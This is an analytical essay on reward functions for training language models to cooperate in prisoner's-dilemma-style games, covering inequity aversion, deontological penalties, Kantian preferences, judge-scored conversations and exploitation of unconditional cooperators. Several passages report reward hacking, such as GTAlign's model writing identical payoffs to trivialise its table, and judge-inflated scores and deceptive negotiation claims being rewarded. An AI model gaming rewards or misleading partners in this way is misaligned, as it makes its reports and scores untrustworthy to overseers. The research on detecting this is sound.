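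Social value orientation is a psychological measure of how much people value their own outcomes relative to others'. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) puts people's measured values into prompts to make language models play more like those people, without any training. A training reward can use the same measure by subtracting a penalty from the learner's own points. The penalty is a weight times the distance between a target angle and the angle whose tangent is the others' average points divided by the learner's own. At a target of 45 degrees, equal outcomes carry no penalty. In the running game, exploiting a cooperator gives an angle of zero, so mutual cooperation becomes stable when the weight is above 4/π (about 1.27), with angles in radians. Mutual defection also stays stable, because it is already at 45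 degrees.

Both rewards depend on the partner's points and on the assumption that unequal results come from unequal behaviour. Demir and colleagues show how this assumption fails with two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. Each entry in the table gives the first prisoner's years, then the second's, as losses.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
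|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

The second prisoner is behind in every cell, so only α matters for that player. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives −6 − 5α and defecting gives −5 − 2α. Defecting is better by 1 + 3α, and the same holds against a defector, so a stronger aversion to inequality gives the second prisoner a stronger reason to defect. The first prisoner is always ahead and, once β is above 1/3, does best by cooperating whatever the other does. The reward then favours an outcome in which the first prisoner cooperates and the second exploits it, because this narrows the gap in sentences. The angle also fails. When both cooperate, the first prisoner's ratio is −6 divided by −1, or 6, which is what the formula would give if the partner were far better off.

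Demir and colleagues propose rescaling each player's points to that player's own range before comparing them. Both prisoners then get 0.67 for mutual cooperation and 0.33 for mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is stable again when β is above 1/3. In longer games, they estimate the range from the lowest and highest values the agent has reached so far. If an agent has only done badly, its estimated range is too narrow, and a slightly less bad result can look like success.

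### Is a one-sided sacrifice better than none?

A reward can also build in fairness by multiplying the players' points instead of adding them. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, is 3 when both cooperate, 1 when both defect and 0 when one exploits the other. The learner therefore does best by matching its partner's move. If it is unsure what the partner will do, it does better by cooperating when the partner's probability of cooperating is above 1/4, so mutual defection is easier to escape than with the inequity-averse reward.

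The geometric mean differs from the utilitarian sum mainly in how it ranks a one-sided sacrifice against mutual defection. The sum gives 4 for the sacrifice and 2 for mutual defection, so it favours cooperating with a defector. The geometric mean gives 0 and 1, so it favours defecting. A reward that ranks the sacrifice higher can make cooperation best whatever the partner does. It then gives an agent no reason to stop cooperating with a defector, so an agent that fully optimises it cooperates unconditionally, and a permanent defector can exploit it in every round. A reward that ranks the sacrifice lower preserves a reason to stop cooperating, but mutual defection stays stable, and two learners that start there may never leave.

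Xu and colleagues choose a middle route. They replace each player's points with their logarithm, so that a point is worth more to a player who has few, and then apply their altruistic mix. The logarithm requires payoffs above zero, and the running game contains a 0. If 1 is added to every payoff, mutual cooperation is stable when α is above 0.16. Their theorem covers only the reply to a cooperator. The same calculation for the reply to a defector gives a threshold of 0.76, so at any α between these thresholds, the learner should cooperate only with cooperators. But the amount added is arbitrary, and adding 10 instead of 1 raises the first threshold from 0.16 to 0.28.

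*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant to write a payoff table for itself and its user as part of its reasoning, pick the best joint action and then answer. The reward is the geometric mean of "user welfare" and "model welfare", so it is zero if either is zero. User welfare is half answer quality and half scores for short answers and quick reasoning. Model welfare also includes answer quality and length, but 40% of it is a score for following the required reasoning format and handling the payoff table properly. This seems more like a designer's checklist than something the model stands to gain.

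The model took a shortcut by writing identical payoffs for itself and the user in every cell, which removes any conflict of interest and makes the best joint action trivial to find. Zhu and colleagues responded by requiring the two payoffs in a cell to differ. They also had a judge model check that the chosen action followed from the table. Neither check tests whether the payoffs reflect what the user would gain.

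### Paying for obedience to a rule

A deontological reward depends on what the learner does, not on the game's payoffs. Tennant and colleagues used the rule "do not defect against an opponent who previously cooperated". The learner loses 3 points for breaking it and gets 0 otherwise. Cooperating therefore earns 3 points more than defecting after the opponent has cooperated, whatever the opponent does next, but the two moves earn the same after the opponent has defected.

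This reward needs much less information than the others. The training program has to remember only the partner's last move, which makes this reward the easiest to use when nobody can see the other side's payoffs. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation both get a perfect score of 0, so the reward alone cannot determine which one a model learns. Permanent mutual defection also gets a perfect score. A learner that switches from cooperation to permanent defection against tit-for-tat breaks the rule twice, because tit-for-tat still cooperates in the round of the first defection. The learner loses 6 points in total and nothing after that.

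The rule also depends on which move the designer labels as cooperation. In Tennant and colleagues' test game where both players earn more from the move labelled as defection, the rule would still penalise that move.

Adding the learner's own points to the penalty gives it a reason to prefer one move after its partner defects. If the partner has just cooperated, the penalty reduces the payoff for defecting from 4 to 1 if the partner cooperates again and from 1 to −2 if it defects, so cooperating is better by 2 in both cases. If the partner has just defected, there is no penalty, and defecting is better by 1, as in the original game. A learner that considers only the current round therefore does best by copying its partner's last move, which is what tit-for-tat does after the opening round. The penalty has to be larger than the gain from defecting, which is 1 point here and would be up to 2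 in the version with a 5-point temptation.

Of all the rewards in the table, this combination comes closest to rewarding reciprocal cooperation directly. Like tit-for-tat, it gives two learners that have both just defected no reason to start cooperating. A reward can also favour a strategy that the learner never finds, so what Tennant and colleagues found when they trained on each reward may differ from what that reward favours.

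### What if everyone acted alike?

The economists Alger and Weibull proposed a different kind of moral preference in 2013, which they called *homo moralis*. It combines self-interest with a version of Kant's test, asking what a player would earn if the other player acted in the same way. For one round of the running game, it is

reward = (1 − κ) · own points against the partner's actual move + κ · own points if the partner made the same move

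Cooperating with a defector gives (1 − κ) · 0 + κ · 3 = 3κ, while defecting gives 1. Defecting against a cooperator gives (1 − κ) · 4 + κ · 1 = 4 − 3κ, while cooperating gives 3. Cooperation is better in both cases when κ > 1/3, so it strictly dominates above that threshold.

This calculation uses only the learner's own points, but it needs the whole payoff table because "what if we both did this?" may refer to an outcome that didn't happen. It works best where both players face the same choice. In chicken, the highest total requires the players to make different moves, so imagining that both make the same move favours swerving and misses the better outcome.

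In the running game, *homo moralis* is indistinguishable from altruism, because setting w to 3κ/4 in the mix of own and partner's points gives the same reward in every cell. The two differ in other games. In a trust game with a low return, a strong altruist still invests and gives money back, whereas a Kantian player keeps the money because the pair would be worse off if everyone invested.

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had to deal with this overlap when they trained GPT-4o towards *homo moralis* with κ = 0.5. They used the formula to calculate the best choice in 400 invented payoff tables, assuming that partners cooperate as often as people did in an earlier experiment, and trained the model to reproduce the reasoning and the answer. They did not use the formula as a reinforcement-learning reward. In four fifths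 of the tables, altruism or inequity aversion would have led to a different choice, so that the examples taught this preference and not another with similar results.

Lu and colleagues also combine the Kantian term with the two inequity penalties in one formula and estimate the weights from choices made by people and by GPT-4o. The estimates give a sense of how large the weights might be before any training.

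| | Being behind (α) | Being ahead (β) | Kantian weight (κ) | Partner must cooperate at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 84% |
| GPT-4o, before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 38% |

The last column uses their formula to show, for the running game, how likely a player must think the partner is to cooperate before cooperating becomes the better choice. No single weight for people is high enough to stabilise cooperation here by itself, but together they are when the partner is reliable. GPT-4o's high β may be misleading, because Lu and colleagues found that its choices hardly changed when the payoffs did. They treat the weights as a summary of its behaviour, not a description of its real preferences.

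### Letting a judge model score the conversation

Most social situations have no payoff table. Sotopia, a simulated environment that Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, covers some of these with role-played conversations. Two characters each have a private goal, such as selling apples at $2.00 a pound or buying them at $1.50. A language model then scores each character on seven things: reaching the goal, being believable, gaining knowledge, keeping secrets, following social rules, maintaining the relationship and gaining financially.

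Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, turned these scores into a reward for each utterance. After a conversation ends, GPT-4o reads all of it and rates each utterance's contribution to the outcome from 0 to 1. The reward is this rating times the final score, so an utterance rated 0.5 in a conversation that scored 9 gets a reward of 4.5. They did this for the goal, the relationship and the knowledge gained, then rescaled and averaged the three rewards. They then trained a separate reward model to predict the average from the conversation so far, because during training the rest of the conversation has not happened yet.

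The average includes the learner's success at reaching its own goal but not the partner's, and only the relationship score directly concerns the partner. Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim can help secure a better deal, and the goal score would reward such a claim if it worked. Whether the reward counts as prosocial depends on how much the relationship score restrains the goal score.

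Their ablations suggest that achieving goals and maintaining good relationships usually go together. Before reinforcement learning, their Qwen2.5-7B model scored 6.76 for goals and 2.49 for relationships on the harder scenarios. Training on the goal score alone raised the goal score to 7.21 and left the relationship score at 2.49. Training on the relationship score alone raised the goal score about as much, to 7.24, and the relationship score to 3.61. The goal score may have risen in the second case because good relations help people reach agreements, or because the judge scores polite speakers generously.

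Yu and colleagues checked for reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what it is supposed to measure, and found that the improvement held with five different judge models and five different partners. Human raters also preferred the full method, but they scored it 5.89 on goals, compared with 7.81 from GPT-4o. Its advantage over training on the goal alone was 0.60 points with GPT-4o as judge and only 0.09 with human raters. Most of the gain from adding the relationship and knowledge scores therefore seems to be something the judge detected and people did not. Switching to another judge model would not reveal this if language models score in similar ways, and Yu and colleagues did find that different models agreed closely on which utterances deserved credit.

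In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both characters. The reward was a combined score for all seven criteria, which GPT-5 gave each character at the end of the conversation. The trained model became better at offering compromises, according to the same judge. In one example, a character who wants fried chicken promises to go to a salad bar the next day. The conversation ends before then, so the judge can credit the promise but cannot check whether the character keeps it. In a repeated game, the next round would show whether the character kept it.

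A single score at the end of a conversation also rewards bad turns when the conversation goes well. Jiang and colleagues report that their small models repeated the instructions or mixed languages, and that without countermeasures, severe reward hacking easily made training fail. They started from good example conversations, used GPT-5 to check every turn, cancelled the reward for any turn that failed, and stopped training when too many turns failed. These checks cover whether a turn is natural, reasoned and well formatted, but not whether it is honest or fair to the other character.

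## What happened when a model was trained on utilitarian and deontological rewards?

Tennant and colleagues trained their small model on four rewards: its own points, the sum of both players' points, a penalty for defecting against a cooperator, and its own points combined with that penalty.

Tennant and colleagues wrote the rewards by hand to avoid problems with the usual way of aligning language models, which is to train them on people's comparisons of answers. Collecting those comparisons is expensive, the raters may not be representative, and nobody states the values that end up in the model. Writing a formula makes the values explicit, but the researchers acknowledge that someone has to write one for each environment.

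### How the training ran

Each run lasted 1,000 episodes. An episode began with a randomly chosen previous round, which the prompt described to Gemma2-2b-it as if it had just taken place. The model then played five rounds, and PPO updated it on its five answers. Since the prompt never showed more than one past round, the agent could learn only how often to cooperate after each of that round's four possible outcomes.

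The opponent was either tit-for-tat or a second language model that was learning at the same time. Tennant and colleagues chose tit-for-tat because it is forgiving, defensive and easy to interpret, so playing against it might teach the model about retaliation and reciprocity. They ran each training setup with five random seeds.

Conference slides by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) list the settings they tried, including a much older model (GPT2-small), letters, digits and random strings as move labels, penalties of 15 and 100 for invalid answers, and payoffs of up to 100 points. The published results come from one combination of these settings. The group also reran the selfish training against tit-for-tat with the two labels swapped. The model cooperated slightly more at the start, but training otherwise went the same way, so a preference for the label "action2" does not by itself explain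 the model's defection.

### What each reward produced

| Reward | Against tit-for-tat | Against a second learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | Learned to defect | Similar |
| Rule penalty | Almost never defected against a cooperator, and came to cooperate in general | Similar |
| Sum of both players' points | Reached mutual cooperation | Slightly more defection |
| Own points and rule penalty | Split evenly between cooperating and defecting, but avoided defecting against a cooperator | Slightly more defection |

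The agent trained on the rule penalty learned to prefer cooperation even after its partner defected, which the rule did not require. Cooperating and defecting both earned 0 in that case. The preference most likely spilled over from the case where the partner had cooperated. The two prompts differ only in the few words that describe the last round, so an update that makes "action1" more likely in one case tends to make it more likely in the other, and the reward does not counteract this. Tit-for-tat also returns cooperation, so an agent that has begun to cooperate rarely sees a defecting partner. If this explanation is right, the extra cooperation is a side effect, and a different model or opponent could produce a different one.

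The deontological penalty was also the easiest reward to learn from, because it depends only on the partner's last move, which the prompt shows, and the agent's own answer. The utilitarian reward, the sum of both players' points, depends on both players' current moves, each of which changes it by 2 points. The agent can predict tit-for-tat's move from the prompt, since tit-for-tat repeats the agent's last move, but it can't predict a learning partner's move this way. This may be why the utilitarian agent defected a little more against a second learner, even though cooperating was worth 2 points more whatever the partner did. Tennant and colleagues suspect that the utilitarian policy converges more slowly in general.

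The agent trained on the combined reward avoided defecting against cooperators, although its choices were split evenly between cooperation and defection. The slides call this a "50%-50%" strategy, while the final paper describes equal probabilities across the five runs. The split doesn't fit agents choosing at random, or a mix of runs that ended in cooperation and runs that ended in defection, because a random agent would defect against half of the cooperators it met and a permanent defector would defect against all of them.

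The structure of an episode suggests a different explanation. Suppose that the agent never defects against a partner who has just cooperated, and that all four starting rounds are equally likely. In the first round, the agent has to cooperate half of the time, because the partner's last move was cooperative in half of the starting rounds. The same is true in the second round, because tit-for-tat has just copied the agent's own move from the random starting round. From the third round on, the agent has to cooperate whenever it cooperated two rounds earlier, because tit-for-tat has copied that move. Such an agent cooperates in at least half of its moves on average, and in exactly half only if it defects every time its partner has just defected.

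Tit-for-tat would therefore produce an even split in this set-up. It is also the strategy that the combined reward favours in a single round.

In later tests the utilitarian agent cooperated almost regardless of what its partner had done. A likely reason is that cooperating raised the sum of the two players' payoffs either way, so the reward gave the model no incentive to respond to its partner's previous move. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been unable to take that move into account, but this is less likely, because the agent with the combined reward was the same model reading the same prompt and evidently could.

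### Why did the selfish agent defect against tit-for-tat?

Always defecting is a poor long-run reply to tit-for-tat, and it does worse than cooperating even over the five rounds of a single training episode. Starting from a random previous round, an agent that always cooperates with tit-for-tat averages 13.5 points, while one that always defects averages 6.5.

The agent missed these points because the published reward formula counts only the current round. The software also suggests that later rounds did not count. The group used TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models by reinforcement learning. TRL's PPO trainer at the time treated each prompt and its answer as a complete episode. It attached the score to the end of the answer and applied its discount factor across the answer's tokens, not across the rounds of a game. To make later rounds count, a programmer would have had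 to add their points to the score beforehand, and Tennant and colleagues describe no such step.

Under this scheme, the harm from defecting appears one round later, in a different training example that starts from a worse position. The update on that example compares only the two moves available there, and defecting again earns more reward.

The selfish agent is therefore better described as short-sighted. A learner whose reward included later rounds would have had a selfish reason to cooperate with tit-for-tat, so the agent's defection doesn't show that self-interest alone can't lead a learner to cooperate with it. The comparison between the "selfish" and "moral" agents partly measures how far ahead each reward requires the model to look.

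The results for the other rewards depend to different degrees on whether the agent looks beyond the current round. The utilitarian reward, which is the sum of both players' payoffs, favours cooperation in each round taken separately, and counting later rounds does not change that. The deontological penalty for breaking a rule favours either cooperation or neither action, whether or not later rounds are counted.

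The reciprocal behaviour that the combined reward produced, however, seems to be due to the short horizon. Suppose that both players have just defected and that the discount factor is δ = 0.9. An agent that keeps defecting against tit-for-tat gets 1 point per round, worth 10 in total. An agent that switches to cooperating gets 0 once and then 3 in every later round, worth 27. So with full credit for later rounds, the same reward and the same opponent would favour an agent that always cooperates, even after a defection.

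### Opponents that do not react

Tennant and colleagues also ran the four trainings against a player that moves at random, a permanent defector and an unconditional cooperator. None of these responds to what the agent does, so defecting earns a selfish agent the most points against each, even in the long run. Among the fixed opponents, only tit-for-tat makes it possible to tell a short-sighted selfish learner from a far-sighted one.

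The opponent also determines how often the moral rule applies. The next table is calculated from the episode design, again with every starting round equally likely.

| Opponent | Share of the agent's moves made just after the opponent cooperated |
|---|---|
| Permanent defector | 1 in 10 |
| Random player | 1 in 2 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 9 in 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | Depends on the agent's own moves |

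Against an opponent that always defects, the rule can apply only in the first round of an episode, and only if the random starting round shows a cooperative move. In the other nine tenths of its moves, an agent trained on the rule penalty alone earns 0 whatever it does, so it has almost nothing to learn from. The combined reward mostly favours defection against this opponent, because only the game points remain. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the rule applies in every round except possibly the first, and an agent could earn nearly the maximum by always cooperating, without learning how to respond to a defector.

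Of the four players, only the random one gives an agent equal practice in both situations, whatever the agent does. A tit-for-tat opponent defects less as the agent settles into cooperation, so the agent gets little training in how to respond to defection.

### A small model, short answers and an ambiguous question

Tennant and colleagues deliberately chose a two-billion-parameter model, Gemma2-2b-it, because they expect many agents to run on phones and other small devices, where only models of about this size fit. They also point out that it scores over 85% on a common-sense benchmark, so it isn't too weak to follow a payoff table. Still, a model this size may learn the game as a mapping from a few words in the prompt to one of two labels. A larger model might recognise the prisoner's dilemma behind the neutral labels, and its earlier training would then influence its choices more.

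The answers are also only two tokens long, and the prompt forbids any explanation. This makes the experiment easy to score, but it leaves no record of why the model chose a move and gives it no room to work out the later consequences of defecting. Current models often write pages of reasoning before they act, and rewarding the final move could affect that reasoning in ways this experiment cannot show.

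*MoralReason* (2025) covers part of this gap. It uses GRPO to train a model to reason in line with utilitarian or deontological ethics, on written moral dilemmas rather than games. On dilemmas unlike the training ones, the deontological model's score for agreement with its framework rose by 0.45, to 0.657. Its utilitarian score ended at 0.265 and its score for virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express, at 0.079. The three scores add up to 1, so a gain for one framework lowers the total for the other two. Training towards virtue ethics worked less well. The results make it plausible that rewards based on moral theories can also shape reasoning models, but a written dilemma has no opponent who could exploit the answer.

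One assumption stated in the slides is that the agent gets its goal from both the prompt and the fine-tuning. The moral rewards can conflict with the prompt's goal, and how much they do depends on what "score" means in the question. Defecting always earns more in the current round, but cooperating earns more over many rounds against tit-for-tat, so the moral agents may have given the better answer. The prompt mentions a previous round with the same opponent but doesn't specify how that opponent plays or whether another round will follow, so a model could also learn from this training to assume that the game continues. All of the core runs used this one question. Training with the same rewards but a prompt that asked for the best joint result, or named no goal, would help to separate that assumption from concern for the other player.

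### Replications and extensions

The closest thing to a replication is a model card (a short description released with a model) from moralgym. Like the training with the combined reward, its recipe subtracts a penalty from the game points for defecting against a cooperator and uses tit-for-tat as the opponent. Unlike that training, it uses GRPO, draws new payoffs for each game, varies the prompt layout, and plays only one round after an invented history, which makes the short horizon an explicit part of the design. The card compares two models trained with this recipe, and the table shows how often each cooperates.

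| Last round (agent's move, partner's move) | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, cooperated | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Cooperated, defected | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Defected, cooperated | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Defected, defected | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Gemma became strictly reciprocal. Agents that copied their partner's last move would produce the even split in Tennant and colleagues' experiment. Mistral cooperated unconditionally, although defecting after a defection would have earned it more reward. The training data may have contributed, because the partner had cooperated in three quarters of the invented histories. On the running game's payoffs, scaled from 0 to 1, cooperating would earn 0.5 more than defecting if the partner had just cooperated, and 0.25 less if it had just defected. A model that ignored the history would therefore do best by always cooperating. The released Mistral checkpoint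 had also been trained for only 70 steps. This evidence is weak, because the model card is self-reported, has not been peer-reviewed and gives no results for repeated runs. Even so, it suggests that a reward which produced reciprocity in one small model may not do so in another.

Lu and colleagues trained GPT-4o agents to copy ready-made answers, and a purely self-interested agent for comparison. Copying avoids the credit-assignment problem, but it doesn't show what a larger model would discover by playing.

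*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 paper, goes furthest beyond the original design. It trains language models with explicit moral rewards on purely numerical games for several players that contain no moral language, and then tests the models in unrelated interactive environments. Harmful actions in those environments fell by up to 35%, but only when the training game was a repeated public goods game whose complexity suited the model's ability. Training on two-player reciprocity games, the kind that Tennant and colleagues used, did not produce this reduction.

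## What happens to unconditional cooperators when they meet selfish opponents?

The utilitarian agent that Tennant and colleagues trained cooperated almost every time in later tests against an opponent that moved at random. On the running payoff table, an agent that always cooperates averages 1.5 points a round against a random player, while the random player averages 3.5. This is a mild test, because a random player cooperates half the time and does not look for ways to exploit its partner.

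Piche and colleagues ran a harder test, pairing cooperators with defectors in two games. In Trust-and-Split, the coin game with private hands, they trained one set of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct agents on the sum of both agents' rewards and another on their own rewards alone. In Split No-Comm, the game without messages, they used fixed rules for both players. The cooperator claims all ten of an item that it values more, none of an item that the other agent values more, and five when the values are equal. The defector always claims ten of every item.

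| Game | Pairing | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-and-Split | Summed-reward with summed-reward | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Trust-and-Split | Summed-reward with payoff-only | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68.1 |
| Trust-and-Split | Payoff-only with payoff-only | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
| Split No-Comm | Cooperator with cooperator | 127.5 | 127.5 | 255.0 |
| Split No-Comm | Cooperator with defector | 68.3 | 141.7 | 210.0 |
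| Split No-Comm | Defector with defector | 82.5 | 82.5 | 165.0 |

In both games, a cooperator facing a greedy agent earned less than a greedy agent facing another greedy agent, by 10 points a round in Trust-and-Split and about 14 in Split No-Comm. Compared with mutual cooperation, the greedy agent gained about 14 points in Split No-Comm but less than one in Trust-and-Split, where the cooperator lost about 32.

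The gain is so small because of the rules of Trust-and-Split. When the greedy agent has the high value, a cooperator leaves it all ten coins anyway, so greed changes the result only when the greedy agent has the low value. It then takes five coins worth 1 point each to itself and 10 points each to its partner. By this calculation the greedy agent should average 52.5 points and the cooperator 25, but the trained cooperators got only 17.5. If the greedy agents always claimed all ten coins, the cooperators must have ended up with about 3.5 coins, not 5, in the rounds when they had the high value. They were probably giving up coins even when the coins were worth more to them, perhaps because of what the other agent told them.

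The greedy agents in Trust-and-Split had trained only against themselves, but their habit of claiming everything was enough to exploit these generous cooperators.

### Why a summed reward favours giving to a defector

In the running game, a cooperative move raises the players' total payoff even if the partner has defected in every previous round. The table shows the effect over ten rounds against a permanent defector.

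| Learner's strategy | Learner's points | Defector's points | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The strategy that leaves the learner with nothing gets the highest utilitarian reward, almost twice that of tit-for-tat, so further training on this reward would strengthen the behaviour that the defector exploits. The same problem arises in Trust-and-Split. When the other agent has the high value, every coin the learner gives up adds 9 points to the sum, whether or not the other agent has ever reciprocated.

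A summed reward does favour withholding cooperation in one situation, when the opponent defects until someone retaliates once and cooperates from then on. Retaliating lowers the sum from 4 to 2 in the current round and raises it from 4 to 6 in every later round. With discount factor δ, an agent that maximises the discounted sum would therefore retaliate when 2δ/(1 − δ) > 2, which means when δ is above 1/2.

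The agents could not have learned this in either experiment. Tennant and colleagues' reward in effect excluded later rounds. Piche and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.96 in Trust-and-Split, but each summed-reward agent trained with a partner that had the same reward, so it had no persistent defector to correct.

### Do unconditional cooperators breed defectors?

A selfish learner is never punished for defecting against an unconditional cooperator, so training should make it defect. Simulations with much simpler learners showed this before anyone tried it with language models. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, paired learners that store an estimated value for each move in a table. Each pair played 10,000 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with rewards of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 2 each for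 mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 1.

Learners cooperated fully with one another when rewarded for the sum of payoffs, for obeying the rule against defecting on a cooperator, or for cooperating with anyone (the "kindness" reward). A selfish learner exploited each type in all 100 runs. The rule allowed its follower to defect in return but did not reward doing so.

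Only the learner rewarded for equal payoffs avoided exploitation, by settling into mutual defection with the selfish learner. It was also a worse partner, since half of the runs between two such learners ended in mutual defection. Rewarding equality and kindness in equal parts removed the protection. In a single round against a defector, the mixed reward works out to 0.7 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting, so the bonus for kindness outweighs the penalty for inequality. Defecting becomes the better reply only when equality has more than 5/8 of the weight. The mixed learner in the simulations also became defensive only when equality had a very high weight.

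In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained populations of 16 learners, who chose their partners after seeing everyone's last move and then played the running game. In each population, eight learners shared one reward and the other eight had eight different rewards, one each. Populations with a majority of utilitarian or kind learners reached about 70% cooperation. However, the one selfish learner among the utilitarians cooperated only about 10% of the time in the second half of training, little above the 5% that the researchers treat as chance. The selfish learner cooperated most, at nearly 40%, among equality-seeking learners, who themselves cooperated only about 40% of the time.

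Rule-following learners earned the fewest game points of any type. They preferred aggressive partners because their reward penalized them only for defecting against a cooperator, so they could never break the rule if they always picked defectors. When rule-followers were the majority, the aggressive players they picked earned especially high scores.

The utilitarian reward does better here because it is 6 with a cooperative partner and 4 with a defector. This gives a learner a reason to look for another partner, but not to retaliate. The protection requires a choice of partners, which the two-player language-model experiments do not offer.

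Selection, like learning, can favour defectors, as it did when GPT-4o disappeared from the population that Tewolde and colleagues simulated. Unconditional cooperators can also undermine a population that would otherwise resist defection. Suppose that everyone in a large population plays ten-round games in random pairs, and that each player either plays tit-for-tat or always cooperates. Everyone earns 30 points per game, so tit-for-tat has no advantage. A newcomer who always defects earns 40 points against each cooperator and 13 against each tit-for-tat player. If more than 17/27 of the population (about 63%) always cooperate, the defector scores higher than the others and can spread. Below that share, the tit-for-tat players protect the whole population, including the unconditional cooperators.

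### Mistakes, feuds and forgiveness

The best argument for unconditional cooperation is that it recovers quickly from mistakes. An agent that nearly always cooperates will still defect occasionally, and it can also misread what its partner did. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes how one mistake can leave two tit-for-tat players taking turns exploiting each other, because each copies the other's last move. With the payoffs in the running table, they then average 2 points each instead of 3. Between two unconditional cooperators, the mistake interrupts mutual cooperation only in the round in which it happens.

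The loss grows with the length of the game. If each player makes the wrong move 1% of the time, two unconditional cooperators average 2.98 points a round. Two tit-for-tat players average about 2.90 over ten rounds, 2.24 over 200 rounds and 2.00 in the long run. However rare the mistakes are, tit-for-tat players eventually defect half the time. The ten-round games in most of these experiments are therefore too short to show much of this loss.

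Game theorists have proposed several strategies that retaliate but recover from mistakes. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates with a fixed probability after its opponent defects. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 4 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1. The next table gives long-run points per round in the running game. The second column assumes that each player makes a mistake on 1% of its moves, and the other two assume no mistakes.

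| Strategy | With a copy of itself | Against a permanent defector | What the defector gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2.98 | 0 | 4 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 2.98 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one defection in three | 2.94 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.94 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

An agent that punishes defection can therefore get nearly all of the benefit of unconditional cooperation. A defector earns less against each of the last four strategies than the 3 points it could get by cooperating, so it has a reason to start cooperating.

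Tit-for-two-tats looks best here only because the table includes no opponent that exploits its leniency. A player that defects every other round never triggers retaliation and averages 3.5 points, while tit-for-two-tats averages 1.5. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this because it decides at random whether to retaliate. In a long game, it can forgive up to two thirds of defections before defecting against it becomes profitable. Above that rate, opponents can exploit it much as they exploit an unconditional cooperator.

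The success of forgiveness also depends on who else is playing. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) analysed a version of the game in which players take turns. With noise, a strategy that never forgives ends in permanent defection, so forgiveness becomes essential. But forgiving strategies fail if exploiters already dominate the population, or if cooperation is worth too little. In the small example in the table above, the generous player averages 0.67 points a round among permanent defectors, while the defectors earn 1 from each other.

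Mistaking a cooperative partner for a selfish one can do more damage than the reverse. Suppose an agent must decide before a ten-round game whether to cooperate or defect throughout. If it mistakes a tit-for-tat player for a permanent defector, it earns 13 points instead of 30, a loss of 17. If it mistakes a permanent defector for a tit-for-tat player, it earns 10 points fewer than it would have by defecting. *Optimism brings accurate perception in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) found the same pattern in simulations of players with limited memories, where cooperators also scored better when they tolerated the first few defections. These results support starting out trusting, but not continuing to cooperate after ten defections.

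A learner may still fail to find a forgiving strategy. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated players adjusted their strategies to raise their own payoffs. They ended up always defecting when they all learned at the same rate, but reached generous tit-for-tat and came close to the best possible joint payoff when their learning rates differed. Language models trained in self-play necessarily share a learning rate, although they learn very differently from these players.

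### Is it better to accept losses or to retaliate?

A designer who cares about the total reward has a reason to make agents cooperate even with greedy opponents. In Trust-and-Split, a cooperator and a greedy agent earned 68.1 points between them, compared with 55 for two greedy agents. In Split No-Comm the totals were 210 and 165. Retaliation would destroy that surplus. But the greedy agent gains more than the whole surplus, so the cooperator does worse than if it had also been greedy. If the cooperator is buying or negotiating for someone, that person loses money. Unconditional cooperation is easier to defend when one organisation runs all the agents, since it can give them a shared reward and keeps the surplus whichever agent earns it.

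An agent that cooperates for too long harms the person it represents, who can see the losses and stop using it. An agent that retaliates by mistake harms someone who did nothing wrong, and may start a cycle of retaliation that neither owner wanted. A designer might reasonably prefer the first mistake, at least when the stakes are small. But if the same model acts for thousands of people, anyone who discovers that it never retaliates can exploit all of them.

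Training an agent to retaliate can also unintentionally teach it to exploit unconditional cooperators. Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment, their opponent-shaping method, to train agents that cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors. Against unconditional cooperators, these agents earned 134 points a round to the cooperator's 102.7 in Split No-Comm, and 44.9 to 37.1 in Trust-and-Split, though results varied widely between runs. Against copies of themselves in Trust-and-Split they averaged 41.6, well below the 49.9 that summed-reward agents earned together. Two of the eight training runs had ended in greedy play, which accounts for about two thirds of that gap. All of these agents were seven-billion-parameter models trained with one method, so the results are better evidence that reciprocity is hard to train reliably at this scale than that reciprocity itself is flawed.

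## How can a model be trained to cooperate only with those who cooperate?

An agent trained on the sum of the players' scores keeps cooperating with a defector, while one trained only on its own score learns to defect. Tennant and colleagues got reciprocal play by adding a penalty to the agent's score, but this apparently worked only because their reward counted just the current round. Opponent shaping keeps the agent's own score as the reward and changes how the agent learns from it. Each update takes into account that the agent's play affects what the other player learns. "Opponent" here means any other player, friendly or not.

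### Anticipating the partner's next update

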